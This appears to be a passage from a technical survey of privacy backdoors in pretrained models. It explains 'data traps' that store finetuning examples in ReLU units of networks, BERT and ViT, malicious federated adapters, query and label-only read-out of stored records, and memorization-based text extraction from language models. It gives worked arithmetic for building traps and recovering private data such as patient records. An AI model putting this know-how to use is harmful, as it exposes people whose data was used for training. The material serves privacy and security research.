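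The false examples can be very far from the real ones if the training data leaves some direction unused. For example, the corner pixels in pictures of handwritten digits are almost always black. Refael and colleagues showed that for such data, if a network with one hidden layer has fully reached the theorem's solution, false training sets exist at any distance from the true one.

They also tested whether the search finds the true set anyway. They trained a network on 500 artificial points, all at distance 1 from the origin, then started the search at various distances. The results all fitted the equations about equally well, but searches that started further out gave results further from the real points. In another test, they added a constant to every pixel value before training on CIFAR-10, without telling the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the recovered pictures had only vague features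 of the originals, and with a shift of 5, the attack failed completely.

This doesn't refute the earlier results, because Haim and colleagues used prior knowledge by penalizing pixel values outside the normal range. Anyone attacking an ordinary image model would know that range. Refael and colleagues concede that a secret shift isn't a proven defense, since an attacker might be able to infer it from the model.

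The two papers also reach different conclusions about long training. Haim and colleagues recovered better pictures from networks trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues conclude that such networks are harder to attack because the false solutions can spread further. The difference may arise because the second result concerns an attacker without prior knowledge. Either way, a large pretrained model that a developer finetunes for a dozen passes is very different from the networks in these experiments.

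### Dividing one gradient by another

An attacker who can choose the weights before training doesn't need to solve such equations. Feng and Tramèr adapted their method from attacks on federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. A central server sends out the model, each participant computes gradients or weight changes on its own records, and the server combines the results. A malicious server can alter the model before sending it.

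In 2021, Fowl and colleagues described such an attack. When an input $\mathbf{x}$ switches a ReLU unit on, the gradient is $g\,\mathbf{x}$ for the unit's weights and $g$ for its bias, where $g$ is again the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output. The server can divide the first gradient by the second to get $\mathbf{x}$, so it doesn't need to know $g$ beforehand.

This works only if exactly one input in the batch switches the unit on. To separate several inputs, the server can give many units the same weights but different biases. The units then compute the same score for each input but switch on at different thresholds. Suppose one unit switches on for scores above 1 and the next for scores above 2, and exactly one input in the batch scores between 1 and 2. If each input has the same $g$ for both units, subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's leaves only that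 input's contribution, and the division recovers that input.

The supplier of a pretrained model has a harder task because the developer never sends back gradients. The supplier sees only the final weights, after thousands of training steps, and any unit that keeps activating during those steps accumulates updates from more examples.

### A unit that works once

Feng and Tramèr (ICML 2024) solved this with a unit that shuts itself off. The first input to switch the unit on changes its weights so much that no later input can do so. While the unit is off, its gradient is zero, so the stored example survives the rest of training. They compare the unit to a latch, the circuit that holds a bit in computer memory.

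The mechanism follows from the update rule. Let $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the captured input and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one step of SGD on that input, the unit has the parameters

$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - \eta g\,\hat{\mathbf{x}}, \qquad b' = b - \eta g.$$

For any later input $\mathbf{x}$, its weighted sum is therefore

$$\mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{x} + b' = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b) - \eta g\,(\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x} + 1).$$

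The unit stays off if the subtracted term is at least as large as the original sum for every input. This requires $\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x} + 1$ to be positive and $g$ to be positive and large enough. The attacker can meet the first condition by scaling all input values to between 0 and 1, so that the dot product of two inputs is never negative.

Take a trap with two inputs, weights (0.5, −0.3) and bias 0.1. The training example (0.8, 0.2) gives it a weighted sum of 0.4 − 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.44, which switches it on. Suppose that the step $\eta g$ is 100. The new parameters are

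$$\mathbf{w}' = (0.5 - 80,\ -0.3 - 20) = (-79.5,\ -20.3), \qquad b' = 0.1 - 100 = -99.9.$$

All three numbers are negative and inputs are never negative, so the weighted sum can't rise above −99.9. The trap has shut for good.

An attacker with white-box access subtracts the original parameters from the final ones, which gives changes of (−80, −20) and −100. Dividing the first change by the second gives exactly (0.8, 0.2). Dividing the final parameters without subtracting would give (0.796, 0.203), which is close because the step was much larger than the starting values.

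A small step wouldn't have shut the trap. With $\eta g = 0.1$ the parameters become (0.42, −0.32) and 0, and the same example still gives a positive sum of 0.272, so it would switch the unit on again in the next pass over the data, and other examples might too.

Shutting is easier with real pictures than this example suggests. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the product $\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ adds up 3,072 terms. For two uniform grey pictures with every value at 0.5, the product is 768, so even a modest $\eta g$ subtracts a lot from the weighted sum.

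### Why the gradient usually has the right sign

The attacker must also make $g$ positive without knowing the captured example's label or the weights in the developer's new final layer, which usually start out random. Feng and Tramèr do this by connecting the trap to a second hidden unit through a very large weight $A$. The second unit feeds into the new layer, with weight $u_i$ for class $i$. If $s_i$ is the confidence score for class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then

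$$g = A\sum_{i=1}^{C}(s_i - y_i)\,u_i,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes.

Suppose three classes have weights 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, and $A$ is 5,000. The trap's output of 0.44 becomes 2,200 at the second unit and adds 1,100, 220 and −660 to the three logits. These amounts are far larger than what the rest of the network contributes, so the model predicts the first class with near certainty, whatever the picture shows.

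If the correct class is the second, $g$ is 5,000 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 2,000. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch of one example, the step is 100, as in the example above. $g$ is also positive if the correct class is the third, because the model always predicts the class with the largest weight, and subtracting any other weight from the largest leaves a positive number.

If the first class is correct, the method fails, because the prediction is then right and training does not reduce the trap's output. The value of $g$ is zero or negative, and a negative step opens the trap further. With a step of −100, the trap in the example would end up with weights (80.5, 19.7) and a bias of 100.1, and would switch on for every input.

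Because the new layer starts out random, the class with the largest weight matches the correct one with probability about $1/C$. The trap therefore shuts with probability $1 - 1/C$, or 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper at one point calls $1 - 1/C$ the probability of failure, but this is a slip, since it contradicts both the derivation and the paper's estimate that $k$ well-adjusted traps capture $k(1 - 1/C)$ inputs.

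The phrase "guaranteed success" in the paper's abstract is too strong for tasks with few classes. In a model that only decides between "benign" and "malignant", each trap has an even chance of failing. An attacker who also supplies the final layer can do better by connecting each trap to a class that its captured examples are unlikely to belong to. The attacker could supply that layer by, for example, releasing a finished medical classifier for hospitals to finetune.

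### Choosing how rarely a trap switches on

If too many inputs can switch on a trap, it is likely to catch several from the same batch. Their gradients add up before the update, so the division returns a weighted average of those inputs. If the trap in the example caught (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), and $g$ were three times as large for the first, the attacker would recover (0.65, 0.3), which matches neither. A trap that is too hard to switch on may never catch anything.

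Let $p$ be the fraction of training inputs that switch on a given trap at the start. With $D$ training examples and batches of size $B$, Feng and Tramèr want

$$p > \frac{1}{D} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p \ll \frac{1}{B}.$$

The first inequality means that at least one example in the data set can be expected to switch the trap on. The second makes it unlikely that two will do so in the same batch. With 10,000 examples and batches of 64, $p$ should be above 0.0001 and well below 0.016. At $p = 0.001$, about ten examples can switch on the trap, which captures whichever comes first. The chance that another is in the same batch is about 6%.

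The attacker sets $p$ through the trap's bias, which requires a rough estimate of the scores that the private data will produce. The wide range leaves room for error, and a similar public data set could provide the estimate. In their experiments, Feng and Tramèr instead set the thresholds using the finetuning data itself, which a real attacker wouldn't have. They allowed about ten examples per trap to simulate an imprecise estimate.

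The traps need different weights to catch different examples. If the weights are random, the attacker can't control which examples the traps catch. To target the attack, Feng and Tramèr used pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set as the weights. The traps then caught training pictures that resembled those pictures, often with very similar backgrounds. Someone looking for a particular kind of scan could presumably use a similar scan as the weights.

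### The test on CIFAR-10

Feng and Tramèr first tested the traps in a small fully connected network with 256 hidden units per layer, 64 of which were traps. They trained it with ordinary SGD on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for 20 passes, or about 3,100 steps. The weight $A$ was between 500 and 1,000.

Most of the recovered pictures shown are indistinguishable from the originals. With ten classes, about 58 of the 64 traps should shut if all are well adjusted. Some traps caught two pictures in one batch and held a blend of both. Others caught a correctly classified picture, failed to shut, and collected so many later pictures that nothing was recognizable. These failures were rarer with CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, and did not occur when the attacker also chose the final layer.

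The attack recovers at most one picture per trap, so 64 traps can expose only a small fraction of 10,000 pictures. This is still serious for the people concerned. The attacker can read the stored pictures out of the weights in a few seconds on a laptop, without running a search or choosing among thousands of candidates.

### Traps for whole sentences and pictures

Feng and Tramèr then built traps into two pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many image models. ViT-B/32 classifies pictures, and BERT processes text. Both split their input into tokens and represent each token as a list of 768 numbers. BERT's tokens are words or word fragments, and ViT's are 49 square patches of the picture. Twelve blocks then process these lists in sequence, each combining information across tokens and also processing each token separately.

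A simple trap in such a network would capture single tokens, perhaps one word each from many different sentences. To capture a whole sentence, the attacker needs a set of traps, one for each position, that all switch on for the same sentence.

Feng and Tramèr set aside part of each token's list of numbers for the traps. In BERT, 512 of the 768 numbers are still used for the model's normal computation, 192 hold information for the traps, and 64 carry the traps' outputs to the end of the network. In ViT, the split is 448, 256 and 64. The information for the traps includes a position key, which is different for every position, and a sequence key, which is the same for all tokens of one input. They obtain the sequence key by setting the first attention layer's weights so that it averages over all the tokens.

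A trap adds a score for the position key to a score for the sequence key. Suppose the right position scores 10, a wrong one scores at most 1, and sequence scores range from 0 to 1. A trap with a threshold of 10.9 then stays off for every token in the wrong position, and switches on for a token in the right position only if the sequence scores above 0.9. The other traps in the family apply the same test at their own positions, so together they capture every token in the sequence. Their outputs feed into a single number, so they share one gradient signal and shut together.

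The traps' outputs still have to pass through the rest of the network and produce a large enough gradient. Feng and Tramèr use the next layers to amplify these outputs and to erase the keys, which would otherwise interfere with the model's normal operation. The last block averages the outputs into the token that the new final layer uses for classification.

Layer normalization interferes with this. It subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so a large trap output would shrink the token's other numbers and the gradient. Feng and Tramèr avoid this by adding a large constant to some of the numbers. For example, adding 1,000 to the last two entries of (1, 2, 3, 4) gives a standard deviation of about 501, and changing the 1 to a 5 lowers it only to about 500. The layer now divides by nearly the same number every time, so the attacker can cancel the division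 with the layer's scaling factors.

Both models also use GELU units, which are similar to ReLU units but give a small nonzero output when their weighted sum is negative. A GELU trap therefore never shuts completely and keeps storing traces of later inputs. The difference from a ReLU is negligible for sums above 10 or below −10, so Feng and Tramèr scale up the traps' inputs. They also make the next layer suppress small outputs, which keeps unintended gradients weak.

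### What the attack recovered from ViT and BERT

The developer in these tests finetunes all the weights. Feng and Tramèr finetuned ViT on Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, and BERT on TREC-50, a set of questions sorted into 50 types, each for 12 passes over the data. They recovered recognizable photographs, but only in greyscale and at low resolution, because the 64 numbers set aside for each patch hold 8 × 8 pixels.

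The attack recovered many of the questions almost word for word, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?" Some had stray words at the end. A short question doesn't activate the traps for later positions, so those traps stay open and may capture words from another question.

The traps made ViT noticeably worse:

| Version of ViT | Test accuracy on Caltech 101 |
|---|---|
| Original model, finetuned | 95.0% |
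| Reduced model without traps, finetuned | 91.3% |
| Reduced model with traps, finetuned | 82.6% |

Removing blocks and features to make room for the traps lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and adding the traps lowered it by nearly nine more. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate by starting with a larger model. A developer who compared the download with a clean copy would see the difference, but one without a clean copy might accept 83% accuracy. The tampered BERT reached 78% on TREC-50, but the paper gives no accuracy for an untampered BERT on that task, so it is unclear how much accuracy it lost.

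These figures come only from finetuning runs in which the model remained useful. In a transformer, a trap that fails to shut can send large gradients through the rest of the network and ruin it. Feng and Tramèr reduced this risk by keeping the number of traps below the number of classes, but some risk remains. With 101 classes and 30 trap families, the chance that every family shuts is $(100/101)^{30}$, or about 74%. They argue that a developer whose run failed would try again with other settings, which gives the attack another chance. The developer might instead switch to a different model.

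The training settings probably also helped the traps work. According to the paper's appendix, the learning rate was 0.2 for the pretrained part of ViT and 0.0001 for the new final layer, which keeps the final layer's random weights almost fixed. However, an attacker can't control a developer's learning rates.

### Storing one text per unit in federated finetuning

Many developers finetune a language model by freezing its pretrained weights and training small added modules called adapters. The best-known kind, LoRA, represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two narrow matrices, which have far fewer entries to train. Feng and Tramèr left this kind of finetuning to future work.

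*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroImprint, an attack on adapters in federated learning. A malicious server supplies an adapter for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. The adapter shortens these lists and joins all the lists from a text into one, so that a single unit can store the whole text.

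All the storage units have the same weights and so compute the same score for a text, but each responds only to its own narrow band of scores. An ordinary ReLU returns zero only below a threshold, so Shi and colleagues replaced it with a function that also returns zero above the band. The server needs texts similar to the victim's to place the bands.

In the main tests, the victim had 800 texts and the adapter had 2,000 units. The attack recovered 53% to 80% of the texts, depending on the model, data and optimizer (the abstract gives 59% to 79%). Chance collisions explain most of the losses. If the texts fall into the 2,000 bands at random, a given text is alone in its band about 67% of the time. When the server set the bands using a different data set from the victim's, recovery ranged from 25% to 74%.

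With SGD, the recovered texts were nearly exact. AdamW, a variant of Adam that is more common for language models, gave much rougher results. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the first gradient a weight receives moves it by about the same amount, whatever the gradient's size. The change shows little more than the gradient's sign. The lists that represent tokens contain positive and negative numbers, and their signs are often enough to identify a word or a similar one. Pixel values are never negative, so under the same approximation Adam would move nearly all of an image trap's weights by equal amounts and lose the picture, but Feng and Tramèr's experiments used SGD.

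Shi and colleagues measured quality by similarity of meaning, so a recovered record can score well despite important errors. One test record describes a patient who died at 2:20 p.m. The version recovered under AdamW garbled the time, and a language model then turned that text into a fluent record that put the death at 7:20 a.m. An attacker would learn the patient's illnesses from this record but couldn't trust the details.

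In the tests, the models performed almost equally well with and without the attack. The paper also argues that the adapter can't affect performance, because it adds the same amount to every number in a token's list and layer normalization subtracts that amount again. If the adapter's output cancelled exactly, however, it would have no effect on the loss, $g$ would be zero and the units would store nothing. The attack did recover texts, so some of the output must have remained after normalization.

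Recovery rates were about the same, at 63% to 80%, when the victim used LoRA in the transformer blocks, but the adapter supplied by the attacker's server was still a full-size module. Shi and colleagues say LoRA is unsuitable for the storage units because its narrow matrices would lose too much of the stored information. The LoRA results therefore apply to victims who also train the attacker's adapter, and don't show that using LoRA alone exposes training data.

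NeuroImprint is also less suited than the data trap to attacking a developer who downloads a model and finetunes it alone. The server collected the weights after 16 steps with batches of 50, exactly one pass over the 800 texts, while the data trap has to survive many passes. Anyone who read the model's code would also see NeuroImprint's special activation function. Feng and Tramèr built their traps by setting the weights, and kept the GELU units and layer normalization partly because changing them might make the attack too obvious. They made one small change to BERT's architecture, replacing the tanh after the last block with a ReLU.

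## Reading the stored example out through queries

A shut data trap holds a training example in its weights, but an attacker who can only send queries can't see them. Feng and Tramèr point out that getting the example is then an extraction problem. If the attacker can recover the trap's parameters from the model's answers, dividing the weights by the bias gives the example. The attacker needs to recover only one first-layer unit.

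Their paper covers this in a short section, "Towards Black-box Data Reconstruction", and the evidence is a single recovered picture. The word "Towards" is fair, because the method works on a simple network under favorable conditions.

### Why a trap is easier to recover than a whole network

Exact extraction works only on small networks and usually needs outputs in 64-bit precision. Feng and Tramèr give three reasons why a trap is an easier target.

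The trap is in the first layer, so the attacker sets its inputs directly and doesn't have to recover any other layer. In the CIFAR-10 network of the previous section, a single trap has 3,072 of the first layer's roughly 786,000 weights.

Low precision is also enough to read out a stored image. Carlini and colleagues needed very accurate weights because errors grow from layer to layer. A pixel has only 256 levels, so an error of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 is invisible. This error is about 2,000 times larger than the one their 2020 method left in first-layer weights before refining them.

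Finally, the trap's output is multiplied by the very large weight that the attacker installed to make the trap shut. In the two-pixel example, this weight is 5,000, and after the capture the trap's weights are (−79.5, −20.3) and its bias is −99.9. Moving the first input 0.001 past the critical point raises the next unit's output from 0 to nearly 400. The rest of the network changes little over such a short distance, so the attacker can treat the whole model as one ReLU unit.

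The attacker doesn't need to determine the unit's sign either, because only the ratio of each weight to the bias matters, and the unknown factor cancels in that ratio whether it is positive or negative.

### One coordinate at a time

The attacker sets every input to zero except one and varies that one. If the trap's final parameters are $\mathbf{w}'$ and $b'$, and only input $i$ is nonzero, with value $c$, the trap's weighted sum is $w'_i c + b'$. It reaches zero at the critical point

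$$c_i = -\frac{b'}{w'_i}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{w'_i}{b'} = -\frac{1}{c_i}.$$

The ratio on the right is approximately the captured value of input $i$. The attacker repeats this for every input and obtains the whole example.

Feng and Tramèr say that each critical point takes just two queries. One way to achieve this is to make both queries on the side where the trap is on. The model's output there is almost a straight line, and two points are enough to calculate where the line reaches zero. In the example, the attacker can query each input at −10 and −20:

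| Input varied | Weighted sum at −10 | Weighted sum at −20 | Critical point $c$ | $-1/c$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 695.1 | 1,490.1 | −1.257 | 0.796 | 0.8 |
| Second | 103.1 | 306.1 | −4.921 | 0.203 | 0.2 |

The attacker sees logits instead of these sums. The later layers multiply the sums by a large unknown constant, but this doesn't move the point where the line reaches zero. The ordinary part of the network also adds a comparatively tiny amount to the logits.

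The small errors in the last two columns come from the trap's original weights, (0.5, −0.3), and its original bias, 0.1. Let $S$ be the size of the capturing step, $\eta g$, which was 100. The final weight is $w_i - S\hat{x}_i$ and the final bias is $b - S$, so

$$-\frac{1}{c_i} = \frac{S\hat{x}_i - w_i}{S - b} = \hat{x}_i + \frac{b\,\hat{x}_i - w_i}{S - b}.$$

The last term is the error. For the first input it is (0.08 − 0.5)/99.9, or −0.0042, and for the second it is (0.02 + 0.3)/99.9, or 0.0032.

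A smaller step can cause serious errors even though the trap still shuts. With $S = 2$, the final parameters are (−1.1, −0.7) and −1.9, and the attacker would read (0.58, 0.37) instead of (0.8, 0.2). But the attacker chose $w_i$ and $b$, so the only unknown in the correction is $S$, which is the same for every pixel. The attacker could calculate $S$ from one pixel whose value they already know, such as part of a border that is always white. Feng and Tramèr don't discuss this correction, which follows from the formula above.

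The logits can also reveal the captured example's label. The 
step that shuts the trap also changes the final layer, if that layer trains at the same rate. In the numerical example, the trap sent a value of 2,200 to the final layer and the learning rate was 0.05, so the step lowered the weight for the wrongly predicted class by 110 and raised the weight for the correct class by the same amount. These weights don't change again because the trap stays off for the rest of training. When a query later switches the trap on, the logit for the captured example's correct class rises sharply. This too is a deduction from the update rule, not a result in the paper.

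### The queries have to leave the normal range

Feng and Tramèr mention in passing that the attacker can submit any real numbers as inputs. The update rule shows that the attack requires this. A shut trap outputs zero on every valid picture, so what it stores doesn't affect the model's answers to those pictures. An attacker restricted to valid pictures can't read the trap, however many queries they send. They could even make a copy that matches the model on every valid picture without recovering the stored example.

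When the capturing step is large, the trap switches on only if

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x} < -1,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the stored example and $\mathbf{x}$ is the query. The stored values are never negative, so at least one value in the query must be.

If only one input is nonzero, it has to be −1 or lower to turn the trap on. Darker pixels require more negative queries. The critical point is near −2 for a stored value of 0.5 and near −100 for 0.01. The darkest value above black, 1/255, requires about −255. If the trap is still off there, the attacker can record the pixel as black. But the attacker doesn't have to locate distant critical points as precisely. Misplacing the one at −100 by a whole unit changes the recovered value by only 0.0001.

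The queries can stay much closer to the valid range if the attacker changes all the inputs together. Suppose the trap stores a uniform grey picture with 3,072 values of 0.5, which add up to 1,536. Setting every input to −0.0007 gives a product of about −1.08, which is enough to switch the trap on. The service's operators could easily mistake such small negative numbers for rounding errors. But if the service replaces negative values with zero, or accepts only ordinary image files, these queries can't switch the trap on.

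### What the experiment showed

Feng and Tramèr tried the method on a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 and recovered one of its training pictures. They report that the full attack needs under 10,000 queries. This is plausible, because two queries for each of a picture's 3,072 values make 6,144, and the rest could be used to find where the trap switches on and to check the results. At Google's 2016 price, 10,000 queries would cost $5.

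The 2020 method would need about 12,300 queries to measure a unit with 3,072 inputs, because it uses half of those queries to find the relative signs of the weights. In principle, the attacker could need even fewer than 6,144. While the trap stays on, its contribution to the logits is a linear function of the inputs, with 3,072 weights and one bias. These numbers can be determined up to scale with 3,073 well-chosen queries, by the equation counting that Tramèr and colleagues used for linear models in 2016.

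The evidence for the read-out is thin. One picture shows that it can work, but the paper gives no success rate and doesn't describe what happens when a trap has caught two pictures or failed to shut. The evidence that the traps store examples is better. Anshumaan, Chauhan and Choudhary (2026), in *Privacy Backdoors and the Tightness of DP-SGD*, rebuilt the CIFAR-10 network with 64 traps and recovered 56 pictures, close to the 58 that the theory predicts. However, they read the weights directly and did not test the query-based version.

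The test also used about the easiest target available, a network that takes pixel values straight into its first layer, has ReLU units with sharp corners, and returns numerical outputs. Feng and Tramèr didn't try the read-out on their transformers, on a model that returns only labels, or on a service that checks or processes its inputs.

### Separating several traps

The two-query method assumes that only one trap switches on. In a network with 64 traps, setting one input far below zero can switch on most of them at once. The logits then show the sum of their contributions, so a line through two such points doesn't belong to any single trap.

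The attacker would have to find each trap's critical point separately. The line-crossing check from 2020 can do this, since it detects when an interval contains more than one corner. But the attacker must then work out which corners come from the same trap. Suppose one trap stores (0.8, 0.2) and another stores (0.4, 0.5). Varying the first input gives corners near −1.25 and −2.5, and varying the second gives corners near −5 and −2. An attacker who pairs them in order of distance from zero gets (0.8, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.2), neither of which was in the training data.

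Carlini and colleagues' slope measurements avoid this problem. They isolate the one unit that switches at a chosen corner, so all the resulting ratios belong to one picture. The attacker can then calculate the bias from the corner's position.

Reading out the stored example takes about 6,100 queries per trap if the capturing step was large, because the trap's weights then all have the same sign, except those for nearly black pixels. They share a sign because the stored pixel values are never negative. For 64 traps, the total is about 390,000 queries, plus the search for the corners. This estimate combines the 2020 method with the trap's design. Feng and Tramèr don't describe a procedure for reading several traps.

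The logits also help match corners to traps, because each trap has its own final-layer weights and so raises and lowers the ten logits in its own proportions. Two corners with clearly different proportions can't belong to the same trap. The attacker could also avoid the matching problem by planting a single trap, but would then get at most one picture and, with ten classes, have about a 10% chance of getting none.

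### Reading a trap from labels alone

Feng and Tramèr's calculation needs numerical outputs, and confidence scores may not be precise enough. An open trap's large weight can push one logit hundreds of points above the others. A gap of 160 gives the weaker class a score of about $10^{-70}$, which most services would report as zero. The attacker would then see one class at 100% on both queries and couldn't draw a line through the two results.

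For ordinary units, labels are much less informative than scores. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) explains that the points where the predicted label changes do not directly reveal whether any unit is on or off.

For a data trap, though, the label can change almost exactly at the critical point. In the example, suppose another class leads by 10 logits just before the trap switches on. The trap's contribution grows fast enough to overturn this lead within a millionth of a unit past the critical point. The attacker can therefore tell whether the trap is on by checking whether the label has changed.

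This suggests reading out each stored value by binary search. To test whether the first value is above 0.5, the attacker sets the first input to −1/0.5, or −2, and the second to zero. The trap's weighted sum is 59.1, so the trap is on and the value is above 0.5. The test for 0.75 uses −1.333, where the sum is 6.1 and the trap is still on. The test for 0.875 uses −1.143, where the sum is −9.0 and the trap is off, so the value is between 0.75 and 0.875. Eight tests narrow each value down to one of 256 levels, so reading out a whole CIFAR-10 picture takes about 25,000 queries.

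This is an inference from the trap's construction, and Feng and Tramèr didn't test it. It could fail if the model already predicts the class that the trap favours, because the label would then stay the same when the trap opens. The attacker would have to start from a different input. Ordinary units also react to an input of −255 and may change the label themselves. Several traps would again interfere with each other.

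The general hard-label attacks might help with several traps, because they sort the bends in the decision boundary by unit. A shut trap is off for every valid picture, but these attacks can also use random noise, which includes negative values and can switch the trap on. If the trap stores the uniform grey picture and the attacker draws each input from a standard normal distribution, the trap is on for about 49% of inputs. Ito and colleagues showed that these attacks find few bends for units that are nearly always on or off. Units that are on for about half the inputs produce the most bends, so this trap would be easy to find.

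This would probably take many more queries than halving, because the attacker would first have to collect many bends and sort them by unit. The label-only methods could plausibly remove the need for scores, but the attacker would still have to send input values that no valid picture contains.

### Transformers and text

The traps in ViT and BERT would be harder to read. Feng and Tramèr placed them inside the first transformer block, so the attacker's input passes through an embedding, an attention layer and at least one layer normalization before reaching them. If the attacker pushes one input value to an extreme, the normalization may rescale all the others, so that the trap's input no longer changes linearly. GELU units are also smooth, so they have no exact corner to find.

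The transformer traps also shut more firmly. Feng and Tramèr give each trap extra inputs that have the same values for every example. These don't affect which examples switch the trap on, but they add a positive constant $K$ to the product of the stored and later inputs, which makes the trap more likely to stay shut during training. By the same formula, a query would have to bring the rest of the product below $-(1+K)$ instead of $-1$ to reopen the trap, which would put it further outside the normal range.

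When the input is text, the attacker can't choose the numbers directly, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. The attacker therefore can't submit a list with −10 in one position and zeros everywhere else.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, dismiss the attack for this kind of reason. They write that the attacker must feed arbitrary vectors into the model's first layer and observe that layer's output logits. They consider this impractical in their setting, where the attacker types a message to a chatbot and sees only its text reply.

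Zhang and colleagues are right about the inputs, but they overstate what the attacker has to observe. Feng and Tramèr's attacker sees only the output of the complete model, where the large weight makes the first-layer trap visible. Zhang and colleagues also say the attack extracts data from BERT. Feng and Tramèr recovered questions from BERT by reading its weights. They used queries only on the small image network, and they limit their claim about extraction by queries to "simple models".

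The objection applies to chatbots, but many finetuned models aren't chatbots. For example, a model that estimates a patient's risk from 30 laboratory values may take those values directly as numbers. If it is a plain ReLU network with one trap, returns its logits and accepts impossible values such as a negative blood count, then by the same arithmetic an attacker could recover a patient's record with 60 queries. However, such a model often has only two classes, in which case the trap would have failed to shut about half the time unless the attacker also supplied the final layer.

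For language models, Zhang and colleagues use a backdoor that doesn't require recovering any parameters. They train the model before release so that, after a developer finetunes it, it repeats the developer's training queries when asked in a particular way.

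## Getting a finetuned language model to repeat its training text

A language model outputs text, so it can leak its training text without anyone recovering its parameters. Training raises the probability of each token in an example, given the tokens before it. If those probabilities rise far enough for one passage, the model will reproduce the passage when given its opening. Researchers call this memorization, and getting the text out "extraction".

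A model has to get every token right to reproduce a passage. Suppose it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If each correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces it in about 60% of attempts. At 0.9 per token, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts.

### When a match counts as memorization

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. The tester takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. An auditor who has the training data can run this test on every passage, but an outsider would first need a passage's first 50 tokens.

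A model's output can match its training text even if the model hasn't memorized that text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the extreme example of capable chat models, which repeat whatever text a user asks them to repeat, whether or not they were trained on it. Models can also write predictable text correctly without having seen it. The paper therefore measures the probabilities that a model gives to similar passages from outside its training data, and uses them to set the threshold that a training passage's probability must pass to count as memorized.

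In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) finetuned a model on maths problems, then tried to extract the training text with a known method, asking the model to repeat one word over and over. In 10,000 attempts, 3.2% of the outputs shared a run of 25 tokens with the training set. But most of the matches were strings like the answer options of a multiple-choice question, and when they read the matches, they found no real recovery of training text.

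### Text learned before the finetuning

A finetuned model may have memorized text from its pretraining as well as from the developer's private data. Reports of models reciting books are usually about text memorized in pretraining. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) finetuned three chat models on Murakami's novels, and the models then wrote out long passages from books by other authors. Finetuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, but finetuning on computer-generated stories had little effect. One of the models could also be tested as it was before its chat training, and that version already recited the books readily, so finetuning had brought out text the model had already memorized.

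*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) stresses that such experiments measure what a model memorized in earlier training, not what it memorized from the finetuning data. In its example, a researcher finetuned a version of ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface, and the finetuned model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles.

Private records can resurface in the same way. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six models on pairs of names and email addresses and then on unrelated text, which reduced how many of the addresses the models recalled. Finetuning each model on addresses it had made up then raised the share of real ones it recalled by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a control test, the same finetuning raised recall from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses, but didn't raise it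 in a model that hadn't. The attacker must be able to finetune the model, so this mainly concerns developers who publish a model trained on private data or let customers finetune it.

### What an untampered model gives away

An attacker with ordinary query access could ask the model for its finetuning data. Li, Wu and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B finetuned on pairs of instructions and responses. They gave the model 10,000 of the training instructions and compared its answers with the training responses. None matched exactly, and the average BLEU score was 0.146. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

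The model had still learned a lot about the responses. Given the correct text up to some point, it predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. But a model writing on its own continues from its own mistakes. If a training response starts with a line of code and the model starts with "Here's", everything after that is likely to differ. If errors were independent, a model with 83% accuracy per token would get 50 tokens in a row right about once in 11,000 attempts.

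Li, Wu and colleagues designed their attack, Differentiated Data Extraction, around these wrong turns. It finds up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.8, and at each one it generates a new version that continues with the second most likely token. It also generates outputs from a base model without the finetuning. It then keeps two of the finetuned model's versions, the one closest to the base model's outputs and the one that differs most from the other versions.

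The attack improved modestly on simply asking, by 9.96% in relative terms across all settings. When the attacker knew the full instruction, the average BLEU score rose from 0.651 to 0.676 for programming tasks and from 0.390 to 0.445 for maths problems. These scores may overstate memorization, because two competent solutions to the same task look alike. The attacker also needs at least part of each instruction or response, as well as token probabilities, which some newer interfaces no longer return.

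Short secrets are much easier to recover if the attacker knows the text that comes before them. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, finetuned two small models on emails from the Enron collection, including 2,000 that contained phone numbers. They then gave the models the text before each number and let them continue. The share of numbers they recovered depended on how many times the email appeared in the finetuning data:

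| Model | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

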